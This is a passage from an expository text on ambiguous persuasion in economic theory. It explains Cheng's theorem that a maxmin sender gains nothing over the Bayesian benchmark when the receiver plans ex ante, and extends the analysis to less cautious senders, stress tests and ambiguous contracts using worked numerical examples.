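Cheng proved that if both players have maxmin preferences and the receiver follows the best ex-ante plan, the sender's best payoff equals the Bayesian benchmark for any states, actions and payoffs. In the drug example, such a receiver wouldn't give the company every prescription, and no ambiguous experiment would do better for the company than its best ordinary trial.

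Cheng first circulated the result in 2020 and published it in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025 as *Ambiguous persuasion: An ex-ante formulation*. In the 2021 draft, the receiver updates consistently or commits to a plan. The published version makes the plan part of the rules of the game, so the theorem does not depend on any updating rule.

### The game

The sender commits to an ambiguous experiment Π, a closed and convex set of experiments. Convex means that if Π contains two experiments, it also contains every mixture of them with known odds. Adding the mixtures changes nothing for a maxmin player, because a mixture's expected payoff is never below the lowest payoff among its components.

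The receiver observes Π and, before any message arrives, chooses a plan f. The plan gives the probability f(a|m) of taking action a after message m, so it may prescribe lotteries. If experiment π produces the message, the receiver's expected payoff is

R(π, f) = Σ μ₀(ω) π(m|ω) f(a|m) u(a, ω),

with the sum running over states, messages and actions. The sender's expected payoff S(π, f) is the same sum with v in place of u. The receiver picks a plan with the highest worst case, min over π in Π of R(π, f), and breaks ties in the sender's favour. The sender evaluates Π by min over π in Π of S(π, f).

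The receiver, like the sender, now takes a single worst case over whole experiments.

### The proof

The receiver in effect plays against an imaginary opponent who picks an experiment from Π to minimize the receiver's payoff. If the receiver chooses a plan first, the opponent can tailor the experiment to it. The receiver does at least as well when the opponent chooses first, because the receiver can then tailor the plan to the experiment.

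Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 gives conditions under which the order makes no difference. The receiver's payoff is linear in the experiment for a fixed plan and linear in the plan for a fixed experiment. Both sets of choices are compact and convex, the plans because they include lotteries and the experiments because Π includes mixtures. The theorem therefore applies, and

max over f of min over π of R(π, f) = min over π of max over f of R(π, f).

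Call this common value W. Let f\* be the receiver's chosen plan, and let π\* be an experiment in Π that solves the problem on the right, so that no plan earns more than W against it. Since f\* earns at least W against every experiment in Π, including π\*, R(π\*, f\*) must equal W. The receiver's plan is therefore a best reply to π\*.

The rest concerns the sender, whose worst case over Π can't be better than its payoff at π\*:

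min over π in Π of S(π, f\*) ≤ S(π\*, f\*).

Suppose the sender had committed to π\* alone. The plan f\* would still be a best reply, so the receiver would follow it or another best reply that the sender likes at least as much. The sender would then get at least S(π\*, f\*) from an ordinary experiment, which can yield at most the Bayesian benchmark. The ambiguous experiment therefore gives no more than the benchmark. The sender can always reach the benchmark, because a single experiment is a special case of an ambiguous one.

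Before the message arrives, the receiver values both Π and π\* at W. Switching from Π to π\* removes the ambiguity and leaves the receiver equally well off and the sender at least as well off.

### The drug examples again

When the physician in the two-drug example faces the swapped labels, the physician plans to prescribe the generic regardless of the message. This plan is worth 3/2, and it means the company sells nothing.

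To find π\*, let experiment 1 have known weight w and experiment 2 have weight 1 − w. At w = 1, a Bayesian physician earns 2 by following the labels. As w falls, the labels become less informative, and from w = 2/3 down to w = 1/3 the physician does best to ignore them and earns 3/2. Below 1/3 the payoff rises again because the reversed labels become informative. The imaginary opponent therefore picks a weight between 1/3 and 2/3, and "always generic" is a best reply to any weight in that range.

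No other ambiguous experiment would help the company in this example, and the argument is more direct than the general proof. The physician can guarantee 3/2 by ignoring the trial, so the chosen plan must give at least 3/2 under every experiment in Π. As calculated for a physician who may refuse to listen, this limits the probability of the brand to 3/4 under each experiment. A physician who plans ex ante doesn't need the right to refuse, because they can plan to ignore the message.

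The three-drug example is less clear-cut because two of the physician's plans have the same worst-case payoff. With the original pair of experiments, which use messages L and H and no synonyms, the plan "old drug after L, new drug after H" gives the physician a payoff of 2 under both experiments. Replacing the old drug with the generic would give 7/3 under experiment 1 but still only 2 under experiment 2. If ties are broken in the company's favor, the physician prescribes the old and new drugs as the company hopes. The company's worst-case payoff is still 1/2, the Bayesian benchmark, and experiment 2 is the π\* of the proof.

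The synonyms that raised the company's payoff in the 2019 model lower it when the physician is a planner, because they hedge the physician's ambiguity as well as the company's. Only the assignment of plain and starred messages remains ambiguous, and that assignment doesn't matter to a physician who plans to prescribe the generic after both L and L\*. With α = 0.9, this plan is worth 2 + 0.9/3 = 2.3 under either new experiment, while prescribing the old drug after both messages is worth 2. So the physician chooses the generic after both, and the company gets 0.3.

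The biased adviser does not gain from ambiguity either. Suppose b = 1/6 and the adviser divides the range of states into four equal intervals with maximum ambiguity. Under the ex-ante plan, the receiver takes the same action, the interval's midpoint plus b, after either of an interval's two messages, because any advantage from treating them differently under one experiment becomes a disadvantage under the other. This removes the downward shift that the adviser wanted. The strategy then only withholds information, which adds l²/12 to the adviser's loss of b², where l is the length of an interval.

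| Example | Sender's payoff: best single experiment | Ambiguous experiment, interim choice | Same experiment, ex-ante plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs, swapped labels | 3/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Three drugs with synonyms, α = 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Biased adviser, b = 1/6, four intervals | −0.0278 | −0.0208 | −0.0330 |

If a sender designs an ambiguous experiment for a receiver who chooses after seeing the signal, but the receiver instead plans its choices in advance, the sender's payoff falls below the benchmark in all three cases. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the sender's payoff, and a maxmin sender who is unsure which kind of receiver it faces could lose by using an ambiguous experiment.

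### What the receiver gives up in the 2019 model

The minimax argument also shows that receivers who reward ambiguity follow a plan that some other plan beats under every experiment in Π. Suppose a plan f is not a best reply to any experiment in Π. Then for each experiment, some other plan earns the receiver strictly more. Now let the receiver choose f′ to maximize R(π, f′) − R(π, f) while an opponent chooses π to minimize it. The receiver can make this difference positive when moving second, so by the minimax theorem the receiver can also make it positive when moving first. A plan f′ chosen first must work against whichever π the opponent then picks, so this single plan beats f under every experiment in the set.

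Suppose an ambiguous experiment gives a maxmin sender more than the Bayesian benchmark. Then the receiver's strategy can't be a best reply to any experiment in the set, because the last steps of the proof would then rule out the gain. Cheng therefore concludes that all the extra gain in the 2019 model comes from a receiver who departs from the best ex-ante plan. Some other plan would have made that receiver better off whichever experiment was in use.

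This is a much stronger criticism than saying that the receiver is not cautious enough. In the three-drug example with synonyms, the physician gets 2 from interim choices but could have had 2.3. Even the biased adviser's receiver, who gains from listening, has a loss of 0.0069 and could reduce it to 0.0052 by choosing the middle of each interval plus b. The three-drug physician satisfied the participation constraint. That constraint doesn't detect the problem because it compares the receiver's payoff with the payoff from having no evidence, not with the payoff from using the same evidence better.

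### Recommendations are enough again

In the ex-ante game, the sender can restrict messages to recommended actions, as in Bayesian persuasion but not in the 2019 model. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025) gives a short proof.

Start with any ambiguous experiment and the receiver's best plan f. For each experiment π in the set, build a new one that draws a message from π, applies the plan, and reports only the resulting action:

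π′(a|ω) = Σ π(m|ω) f(a|m), with the sum running over messages m.

If the receiver obeys, every action occurs in every state with the same probability as before under each experiment, so both players' payoffs are unchanged. If the receiver could do better by disobeying, say by taking b whenever the recommendation is a, then the receiver could also have done better originally by taking b whenever the plan f prescribed a. So f would not have been optimal, contrary to the assumption. This argument does not rely on single posteriors, so it also holds under ambiguity.

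Obedience also has a simple form for a single experiment. For every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ μ₀(ω) π(a|ω) [u(b, ω) − u(a, ω)] ≤ 0, with the sum running over states.

In the two-drug example, let x be the probability that the trial recommends the brand when the generic is ineffective, and y the probability that it does so when the generic is effective. The physician follows a recommendation of the brand if y is at most x/2, and in that case also follows a recommendation of the generic. The company's payoff is (x + y)/2, so its best experiment among those the physician follows is x = 1, y = 1/2. Persuading the physician always to prescribe the brand would require x = y = 1.

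The no-gain theorem now becomes the claim that every obedient ambiguous experiment contains at least one experiment that is obedient on its own, though the others need not be. In the two-drug example, every member must satisfy y ≤ x/2 because the physician has the outside guarantee of 3/2. In the three-drug example, experiment 2 is obedient on its own and experiment 1 is not.

### When the players see the problem differently

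The proof evaluates the sender's payoff at π\*, an experiment from the receiver's problem, so the sender must consider π\* possible. Cheng notes that the players' sets of experiments need not be identical, as long as the sender's contains the receiver's. A sender who considers more experiments possible than the receiver does has an even lower worst case.

A sender can expect to do better than the benchmark when it rules out experiments that the receiver still considers. Suppose the three-drug company is sure that experiment 1 will run, while the physician allows for both. The physician prescribes the old drug after L and the new one after H, and the company expects 2/3, more than the benchmark of 1/2. But if the company were sure because it had secretly chosen the experiment, the physician would anticipate that choice and prescribe the generic after L, which would cut the company's payoff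 to 1/3.

The sender still gains nothing from ambiguity when the two players have different priors over the states. The receiver's plan is a best reply to π\* under the receiver's own prior, and the sender's worst case over Π, computed with the sender's prior, is no better than its payoff at π\*. Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied Bayesian persuasion with different priors in 2016, and a sender in that setting can sometimes do better than one who shares the receiver's prior.

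For example, suppose the physician thinks the generic is equally likely to work or fail, while the company puts the probability of failure at 3/4. The best single experiment is still x = 1, y = 1/2, because the physician's willingness to obey depends only on the physician's prior. The company now expects to sell the brand with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8. Every member of an ambiguous experiment must satisfy y ≤ x/2, so an ambiguous experiment can't give the company more than 7/8 either.

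The argument requires each player to have a single prior. If the players instead share a set of priors, the imaginary opponent can pair different priors with different experiments, and the average of two such pairs may not correspond to any prior and experiment in the original sets. Cheng has proved that the sender still gains nothing when there are two states and two actions, but leaves the general case open.

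### Other attitudes in the receiver

Maxmin preferences are extreme, and a receiver might take some experiments less seriously than others. One way to model this adds a penalty c(π) to the payoff under each experiment, so that the receiver ranks plans by

min over π in Π of [R(π, f) + c(π)].

An experiment with a high penalty affects the choice only if the plan would do very badly under it. Maxmin is the case in which every penalty is zero. With a convex penalty, the minimax theorem still yields an experiment π\* for which f\* maximises R(π\*, f) + c(π\*). Because the penalty doesn't depend on the plan, f\* also maximises R(π\*, f) and is again a best reply to an ordinary experiment.

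Cheng extends the theorem in this way to all uncertainty-averse preferences, a class that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and three co-authors characterised in 2011. These preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of a taste for mixtures, but they needn't satisfy certainty-independence. The extension still requires the sender to have maxmin preferences and both players to perceive the same ambiguity.

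The argument about dominated plans also applies to receivers who are not averse to ambiguity. It requires only that the receiver avoid any plan that another plan beats under every experiment. For example, a physician who judges each plan by its best case and faces the swapped labels picks one reading of the labels and follows it, hoping for a payoff of 2. This plan is a best reply to the experiment in which that reading is correct. The physician prescribes the brand after one of the two messages, which gives the company 1/2, below the benchmark of 3/4.

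### Lotteries over actions

The minimax theorem needs a convex set of plans, and allowing lotteries over plans makes the set convex. The two-drug example doesn't need lotteries, because always prescribing the generic already hedges between the experiments. In problems that do need them, the sender can benefit if the receiver can't or won't randomise.

In the version of the three-drug example where the old drug is worth only 1/2 to the physician, suppose the company gets 1 if the physician prescribes the old drug and 0 otherwise. The generic is still worth 3 if the new drug is poor and −1 if it is good, and the new drug is still worth −1 if it is poor and 3 if it is good. At any belief, the better of these two has an expected payoff of at least 1, so no single experiment can lead the physician to prescribe the old drug, and the Bayesian benchmark is 0.

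Let the company commit to this pair:

| | New drug is poor | New drug is good |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | message x | message m |
| Experiment 2 | message m | message y |

Message x reveals that the new drug is poor, and message y reveals that it is good, so the physician plans to prescribe the generic after x and the new drug after y. Message m means "good" under experiment 1 and "poor" under experiment 2. To satisfy common support, each experiment can send the message it otherwise never sends with a tiny probability, which hardly changes the numbers. With the prior at 1/2, the physician's expected payoffs depend on the plan for m as follows.

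| Plan after m | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| New drug | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Old drug | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Coin toss between generic and new drug | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the coin, the physician plans to prescribe the old drug after m. The company then makes its sale half the time under either experiment, so its worst case rises from 0 to 1/2. With the coin, the physician no longer wants to prescribe the old drug, and the company's worst case returns to 0.

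Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, found the same dependence in a different part of economics. A principal pays an agent whose effort the principal can't observe, so payments can depend only on the outcome. An ambiguous contract is a set of payment rules, and the agent judges each action by the rule that makes it least attractive.

In one of their examples, the agent can do nothing, work hard at a cost of 20, or choose between two easier actions that cost 10 each. Hard work leads to outcomes A and B with probability 0.2 each, and otherwise to D. The first easy action leads to A or D with equal probability, and the second to B or D with equal probability. The best ordinary contract that induces hard work pays 100 for outcome D, an expected payment of 60. The principal can induce the same effort for an expected payment of 20 by promising 100 for one of A and B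 without saying which.

| Agent's choice | 100 for outcome A | 100 for outcome B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First easy action | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| Second easy action | −10 | 40 | −10 |
| Coin toss between the easy actions | 15 | 15 | 15 |

An agent who can't randomise works hard, assuming ties are broken in the principal's favour. If the agent can randomise, he tosses the coin instead, and the cheap contract no longer works. Dütting and colleagues show that the principal's advantage from ambiguity can be arbitrarily large when the agent can't randomise. Once randomisation is allowed, every ambiguous contract has an ordinary counterpart that leads to the same behaviour and gives both parties the same payoffs.

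Their proof also uses a minimax theorem, but the agent's imaginary opponent may choose any payment rule that costs the principal the same amount under the intended behaviour, including rules outside the original contract. The resulting ordinary contract may therefore be new, whereas in persuasion the ordinary experiment comes from the sender's own set or from mixtures of its members.

Howard Raiffa argued in 1961, in reply to Ellsberg, that someone facing the ambiguous urn could hedge by mentally tossing a coin to pick a colour, which would turn the ambiguity into ordinary risk. In the physician's table, the coin toss is worth 2 only if the physician averages over the coin before taking the worst case. A physician who first finds the worst case of each drug and then averages values the toss at 1, and prefers the old drug. The physician also prefers the old drug when reconsidering after the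 coin has landed. If the coin picks the generic, for example, the new drug no longer offsets the generic's bad outcome.

The physician must therefore follow the coin toss as well as the plan. Sophie Bade has described people who hold the same beliefs before and after an irrelevant event such as a coin toss, and Dütting and colleagues point out that such people can't use the hedge required by their own theorem. Bade has also shown that a mechanism designer can achieve no more with ambiguity than without it when agents are dynamically consistent. This result is the counterpart of Cheng's theorem for the setting that Bose and Renou studied.

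Cheng assumes, as is usual in this literature, that the receiver evaluates lotteries in a way that makes randomizing a hedge against ambiguity. This is reasonable for a receiver who can commit to a written rule, since the rule can include a random draw. It is less convincing for a physician who only forms an intention. The company in the last example might profit from such a physician even if the physician never changed their mind about the non-random part of the plan.

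### The sender's own caution

The theorem depends more on the sender's preferences than on the receiver's. In the 2019 model, the sender's attitude to ambiguity made no difference because synonyms equalised its payoffs across experiments. In the ex-ante game, synonyms can't do this without changing the receiver's plan, so the sender's attitude becomes decisive. The inequality between the sender's worst-case payoff and its payoff at π\* holds only because the sender considers the worst case alone.

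The three-drug pair without synonyms gives the company 1/2 under experiment 2 and 2/3 under experiment 1, and the physician is willing to follow the recommendations. A maxmin company values the pair at 1/2, but a company that puts any weight on the 2/3 values it above the Bayesian benchmark. Cheng and colleagues built their later work on such senders.

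## Gains for a sender less cautious than the receiver, 2021 to 2026

Cheng showed in the 2021 draft that a sender who gives some weight to better outcomes, unlike the sender in the no-gain theorem, can gain from ambiguity. The receiver still has maxmin preferences and follows the best ex-ante plan. Cheng and colleagues later worked out how large the gain can be. Their main example allows larger gains than the drug examples because the two players disagree about very little.

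### A stress test for banks

A regulator designs a stress test, and an investor reads the result. The banks are equally likely to be in bad or good health. The investor can choose a speculative investment, which always harms the economy, or one of two productive investments, called defensive and growth. The regulator cares about the economy as a whole.

| Investor's choice | Banks in bad health | Banks in good health |
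|---|---|---|
| Defensive | regulator 1, investor 1 | regulator 0, investor 0 |
| Growth | regulator −1, investor −1 | regulator 2, investor 2 |
| Speculative | regulator −4, investor 2 | regulator −4, investor −4 |

The investor and the regulator get the same payoffs from the productive investments. They disagree only when the banks are in bad health. In that case, if the investor speculates, he gets 2 instead of 1 and the regulator loses 5.

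Let q be the probability that the banks are healthy. The defensive investment is worth 1 − q to the investor, growth is worth 3q − 1, and speculation is worth 2 − 6q. The investor therefore speculates when q is below 1/5, chooses the defensive investment when q is between 1/5 and 1/2, and chooses growth when q is above 1/2. Without a test, each productive investment is worth 1/2 to both players.

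The regulator's indirect utility is −4 for q below 1/5, 1 − q from 1/5 to 1/2, and 3q − 1 above 1/2. Between 1/5 and 1, its concave closure is the straight line from a payoff of 4/5 to 2. At the prior of 1/2, the line's height is 5/4, which is the Bayesian benchmark. The optimal posteriors are 1/5, with probability 5/8, and 1, with probability 3/8.

To produce them, the test always recommends the defensive investment when the banks are in bad health. When they are in good health, it recommends growth with probability 3/4 and the defensive investment with probability 1/4. This is the same as running a fully revealing test with probability 3/4 and an empty test with probability 1/4, where the empty test recommends the defensive investment whatever the banks' health. The investor sees the recommendation but not which of the two tests produced it.

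If the investor follows the recommendations, full revelation gives both players 3/2 and the empty test gives both 1/2. The weighted average, 3/4 × 3/2 + 1/4 × 1/2, is 5/4. Both players would prefer more revelation if the investor still followed the recommendations, but the investor wouldn't. If the test reveals the state with a known probability λ, following the recommendations gives the investor 1/2 + λ, while speculating after every defensive recommendation gives 3λ − 1. The investor therefore follows the recommendations only if λ is at most 3/4. With λ = 1, the investor would speculate whenever the banks were in bad health, and the regulator's payoff would be −1.

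### The ambiguity premium

Cheng gives the sender α-maxmin preferences, which Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci had analysed in 2004. If the receiver follows plan f, the sender values an ambiguous experiment Π at

α × min over π in Π of S(π, f) + (1 − α) × max over π in Π of S(π, f),

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the sender has ordinary maxmin preferences, and at α = 0 it considers only the best case.

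Suppose the regulator commits to a pair of tests, the best single test and full revelation, and leaves open which one will run. The investor has to choose a plan in advance.

| Investor's plan | Best single test | Full revelation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendations | 5/4 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Speculate after "defensive", otherwise growth | 5/4 | 2 | 5/4 |
| Always growth | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

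No plan earns more than 5/4 against the best single test, so no plan can have a higher worst case. Following the recommendations is therefore optimal, and the regulator's payoff is

5α/4 + 3(1 − α)/2 = 5/4 + (1 − α)/4.

This is above the Bayesian benchmark for every α below 1. It is 1.275 at α = 0.9 and 1.375 at α = 1/2.

No other ambiguous experiment would give the regulator more. By the no-gain theorem, the regulator's lowest payoff can't exceed 5/4. Its highest payoff can't exceed 3/2, because it can get at most 1 when the banks are in bad health and at most 2 when they are in good health.

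The tie between the first two plans could be a problem for the regulator, since the speculative plan is never worse and sometimes better. The regulator can break the tie by having the less informative test reveal the state with probability 0.74 instead of 0.75. The investor's worst case is then 1.24 from following the recommendations and 1.22 from the speculative plan, so the investor strictly prefers to follow them. The regulator's worst case falls by only 0.01.

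In the 2019 model, the drug company gained at the physician's expense. Here, both players get at least 5/4 whichever test runs, so neither does worse than with the best single test. The ambiguity is still necessary, because if the third party chose full revelation with any known positive probability and the best single test otherwise, the overall probability of revelation would exceed 3/4 and the investor would speculate.

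Cheng calls the gain an ambiguity premium and compares it to a risk premium, because it comes from a difference in attitude. The investor plans for the less informative test, while the regulator also takes into account the chance that the more informative one will be run.

### When a premium exists

Cheng's example has the same belief thresholds as the three-drug example. It pairs the best single experiment with one that lowers the first posterior from 1/4 to 1/4 − ε. This reduces the probability of that posterior from 1/2 to 1/(2 + 4ε), so the receiver takes the favourable action more often. At ε = 1/4 the two experiments are the pair with payoffs of 1/2 and 2/3, which an α-maxmin drug company values at α/2 + 2(1 − α)/3.

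To generalise, let π\* be an optimal single experiment and f\* the receiver's best reply to it. Cheng calls the Bayesian outcome Pareto improvable if, for some such pair, there is another experiment π′ that sends the same messages and satisfies

R(π′, f\*) ≥ R(π\*, f\*) and S(π′, f\*) > S(π\*, f\*).

The receiver's plan stays the same in both comparisons. A Bayesian sender can't use the experiment π′ alone, because the receiver would switch to a different plan. Full revelation is such an experiment in the stress test.

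Cheng's theorem states that a premium exists for every α below 1 exactly when the Bayesian outcome is Pareto improvable. Requiring a premium for every such α excludes gains that only an optimistic sender would value. A sender with a low α might accept a worse worst case in return for a better best case, but a sender with α close to 1 would not.

Suppose first that π′ exists, and let the sender commit to π\*, π′ and their mixtures. Since π′ is at least as good for the receiver under f\*, the worst case of f\* is R(π\*, f\*). For any other plan f,

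min over π of R(π, f) ≤ R(π\*, f) ≤ R(π\*, f\*).

So f\* remains a best plan. The sender gets at least αS(π\*, f\*) + (1 − α)S(π′, f\*), which is above the benchmark whenever α is below 1.

For the converse, take an ambiguous experiment that earns a premium at every α below 1, and let f be the receiver's plan. The sender's lowest payoff is at least the benchmark, since otherwise the premium would vanish for α close enough to 1. By the no-gain theorem it is also at most the benchmark, so the two are equal. By the minimax argument, the set contains an experiment π\* to which f is a best reply and at which the receiver's payoff is lowest. The sender's payoff at π\* is at least its lowest payoff and at most the benchmark, so π\* is an optimal single experiment. Because there is a premium, some π′ in the set gives the sender more than π\* does. The receiver gets at least as much from π′ as from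 π\*, so π′ is the required improvement.

This half of the proof assumes that a single ambiguous experiment earns the premium at every α. The theorem as stated lets the sender choose a different experiment for each α, and then the converse can fail. For example, suppose the investor in the stress test has a fourth choice, holding cash, which gives the regulator 1.3 and the investor 1/2 in either state. The investor is willing to hold cash only at the prior. The regulator's best single test now always recommends cash, for a payoff of 1.3. No experiment with the same messages can improve on it, because the investor responds to every message by holding cash.

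The regulator can still earn a premium at any α below 1. It pairs full revelation with a test that recommends cash with probability 0.99 and otherwise runs the old best test. The investor would obey the second test on its own and gets less from it than from full revelation, so it also obeys the pair. Full revelation must also recommend cash with a tiny probability to satisfy common support. The regulator's worst case is 1.2995 and its best case is close to 1.5, so the pair is worth about 1.3015 to it at α = 0.99. For higher α, the old test must be run with even lower probability. The example relies on the coincidence that cash is optimal at exactly one belief, but it shows that the theorem holds only if "premium" means one ambiguous experiment that works for every α.

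The two-drug company can't earn a premium at any α, even if it considers only the best case, because a physician who plans ex ante keeps the probability of the brand at or below 3/4 under every experiment in the set. Cheng makes the same point about the politician and the voter.

### A sender who averages over the experiments

An ambiguity-neutral sender gives each experiment a probability and ranks ambiguous experiments by their average payoff. Cheng and colleagues combine such a sender with a maxmin receiver in an appendix to the November 2026 version of their paper. Both players agree on the experiments' probabilities, but the receiver's worst-case rule does not use them.

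This could happen with an urn of 100 balls, each of which may be any of 100 colours, when nobody knows the mix. The third party draws a ball and runs one test if it is green and another if it is not. The colours are interchangeable, so a neutral regulator gives green a probability of 1/100, but a maxmin investor has to allow for an urn full of green balls.

Cheng and colleagues concede that there may be some tension in assuming that a sender can fine-tune these probabilities while everyone still regards the choice as ambiguous. They think both can hold when a third party has some discretion, within limits set by the sender's instructions, to adapt the experiment to its own private information. They add that the common view could come from shared but limited experience with the third party.

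A maxmin receiver obeys an ambiguous experiment exactly when some weighted average of its worst experiments is obedient as an ordinary experiment. The worst experiments are those that give the receiver the lowest payoff if the receiver follows the recommendations. If there is only one worst experiment, it must be obedient on its own, and the others can be any experiments that give the receiver a higher payoff.

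Both directions use arguments from the ex-ante analysis. If the receiver obeys, then by the minimax theorem there are weights on the experiments such that no plan earns more on average than obedience earns in its worst case. Obedience's own average can equal its worst case only if all the weight is on the experiments that are worst for it. Conversely, if obeying is optimal under a weighted average of those worst experiments, no plan earns more than obedience on average, so no plan can have a higher worst case.

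The regulator can therefore pair full revelation with the empty test. The empty test gives the investor 1/2 and is obedient, since the investor has no better choice without information. The investor follows the recommendations even if the empty test has a probability of only 1/100. A neutral regulator then gets 0.99 × 3/2 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 1.49.

A worse second test doesn't always work. If the regulator replaced the empty test with one that recommended growth in bad health and the defensive investment in good health, the investor would get −1/2 from following it and would do better to ignore it, so the test wouldn't be obedient. Since it would also be the only worst case, the investor would abandon the recommendations.

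Let r₀ be the receiver's best payoff without any information. Provided that some experiment can give the receiver more than r₀, Cheng and colleagues show that the neutral sender's payoff can come arbitrarily close to

max over π of S(π), subject to R(π) ≥ r₀,

and can't exceed it. S(π) and R(π) are the payoffs when the receiver follows the recommendations, and π doesn't have to be obedient.

The upper limit holds because the receiver can always ignore the message. Obeying it must therefore give the receiver at least r₀ in the worst case, and so under every experiment in the set. Averaging the experiments with the sender's own probabilities produces a single experiment that also gives the receiver at least r₀. A neutral sender gets the same payoff from this single experiment as from the whole set.

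To approach the upper limit, the sender pairs the experiment that solves the problem with an empty one that always recommends the receiver's best uninformed choice. Following the empty experiment's recommendation is optimal for the receiver and yields r₀, the lowest payoff in the pair, so the receiver obeys. The sender then makes the empty experiment arbitrarily unlikely. Since this pair approaches the upper limit, a larger set of experiments wouldn't help.

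In the stress test, r₀ is 1/2. Full revelation gives the investor 3/2, so it satisfies the constraint, and the limit is 3/2. The regulator can't reach this limit because, if the probability of the empty test were zero, the investor would know that full revelation was in use and would speculate when the banks were in bad health.

In the two-drug example, r₀ is 3/2 and the formula gives only the Bayesian benchmark of 3/4, because the constraint sets the same limit on the brand as before. In the three-drug example, r₀ is 2. Recommending the new drug when it is good and the old drug when the new one is poor would give the physician a payoff of 2.5. In the poor state, the company can recommend the new drug instead of the old one a third of the time before the physician's payoff falls to 2. The company's payoff is then 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

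| Example | Bayesian benchmark | 2019 model, maxmin sender | Ex-ante plan, neutral sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Three drugs | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stress test | 5/4 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The last two columns show the most the sender can get or approach. For the stress test, the 2019 model gives 3/2 because a companion posterior of 1/5 is enough to keep the investor from speculating when the other posterior is 0. In the three-drug and stress-test examples, a neutral sender can get as much from a receiver who sticks to the best plan as a maxmin sender can from a receiver who abandons it.

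The investor's worst case can be much better than r₀ without lowering the regulator's payoff. Cheng and colleagues point out that the regulator can use the best single test, instead of the empty one, as the less informative member of the pair. The investor's worst case is then 5/4, and the regulator's payoff still approaches 3/2. The regulator is also better off with this pair at any given probability of full revelation, getting 1.4975 instead of 1.49 if that probability is 0.99.

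The outcome depends on whether the regulator learns which test will run before it makes its announcement. With the pair that includes the empty test, a regulator who knew that the empty test would run would expect 1/2 from the ambiguous announcement, and could get 5/4 by announcing the best single test instead. An investor who saw the ambiguous announcement would therefore conclude that full revelation was in use and would speculate.

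Cheng and colleagues prove that a sender with this knowledge gains nothing in any equilibrium if the receiver is ambiguity averse but less extreme than a maxmin chooser. The sender can get at least the benchmark payoff whatever it knows. The receiver's plan is a best reply to an average that gives positive weight to every experiment still possible, and the sender's payoff from that average can't exceed the benchmark. So the sender must get exactly the benchmark in each case.

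This proof doesn't cover a maxmin receiver, who may put all the weight on one experiment. If the less informative test is the best single test, a regulator who knows that it will run gets 5/4 with or without the ambiguous announcement, so she has no reason to withdraw it. A regulator who knows that full revelation will run can then still get 3/2.

### Strong obedience

Cheng and colleagues regard the maxmin receiver as unrealistically favourable to the sender, and the stress test suggests why. Suppose full revelation has probability 0.99 and the other test, which reveals the state with probability 0.74, has probability 0.01. By following the recommendations, the investor gives up 0.5 under full revelation to avoid losing 0.02 under the other test. Speculating after every defensive recommendation would raise the investor's average payoff from about 1.50 to 1.99.

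They also identify a more specific problem, which is that the worst experiment may never send some of the recommendations that the other experiments send. The receiver's response to those recommendations then does not affect the worst case, so a maxmin receiver who breaks ties in the sender's favour will follow them however bad they are.

A less cautious company can gain a lot in the version of the three-drug example where it gets 1 for selling an old drug worth only 1/2 to the physician. The Bayesian benchmark there is 0, and so is a maxmin company's best payoff if the physician can randomise.

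A neutral company can approach 4/5. It pairs an empty trial, which always recommends the generic, with a trial that recommends the old drug four fifths of the time and otherwise recommends the better of the other two drugs. If the physician follows the recommendations, the empty trial yields a payoff of 1 and the second yields 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 3 = 1. Obedience therefore guarantees 1, the most that any plan can guarantee. Tossing a coin between the generic and the new drug whenever the old drug is recommended would raise the physician's payoff under the second trial to 7/5. The payoff under the empty trial would still be 1, however, so the worst case would be no better and the maxmin criterion would rank the two plans equally.

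This gain is fragile. If the empty trial recommended the old drug even once in a million cases, the physician could slightly improve their worst case by ignoring that recommendation, and so would ignore it under the other trial too.

Cheng and colleagues deal with the problem by tightening the definition of obedience. An ambiguous experiment is strongly obedient if some weighted average of the receiver's worst experiments is obedient and, in each state, sends with positive probability every recommendation that any experiment in the set sends in that state. The second condition holds automatically under the more moderate preferences in the rest of their paper, because a receiver with those preferences gives positive weight to every experiment in the set.

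The best payoff a neutral sender can approach is now the highest S(π) among experiments π for which R(π) > r₀ and some obedient experiment covers π's recommendations state by state. Two experiments are still enough. The sender mixes a little of the covering experiment into the empty one, and the result is obedient because a mixture of obedient experiments is obedient. The receiver's worst case then rises slightly above r₀.

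In the example of the poor old drug, the gain vanishes because no obedient experiment recommends that drug. In the stress test, the limit remains 3/2. The regulator only has to make the empty test reveal the state one time in a hundred, so that the test sometimes recommends growth when the banks are healthy. In the three-drug example, the limit stays at 2/3 because the best single experiment already recommends both the old and the new drug in either state. Strong obedience therefore removes the gains that depend on recommendations the worst experiment never sends. It does not address the investor who gives up 0.5 to avoid losing 0.02, so Cheng and colleagues change the receiver's preferences to deal with that case.

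## Gains under moderate ambiguity aversion, 2024 to 2026

An investor less ambiguity-averse than a maxmin chooser would also dislike not knowing which stress test will run, but would consider how likely each test is. Cheng and colleagues use such a receiver in the main model of their November 2026 version, and this receiver still follows the best ex-ante plan.

### Smooth ambiguity preferences

The receiver has smooth ambiguity preferences, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). If a person thinks it equally likely that 40 or 60 of the 100 balls in Ellsberg's urn B are black, a $100 bet on black is worth either $40 or $60 on average. Someone who doesn't mind ambiguity averages the two and values the bet at $50, the same as a bet on urn A. Someone with smooth preferences applies an increasing, concave function φ to 40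 and 60, averages the results, and converts the average back into dollars. If φ is the logarithm, the bet is worth √(40 × 60), or about $49.

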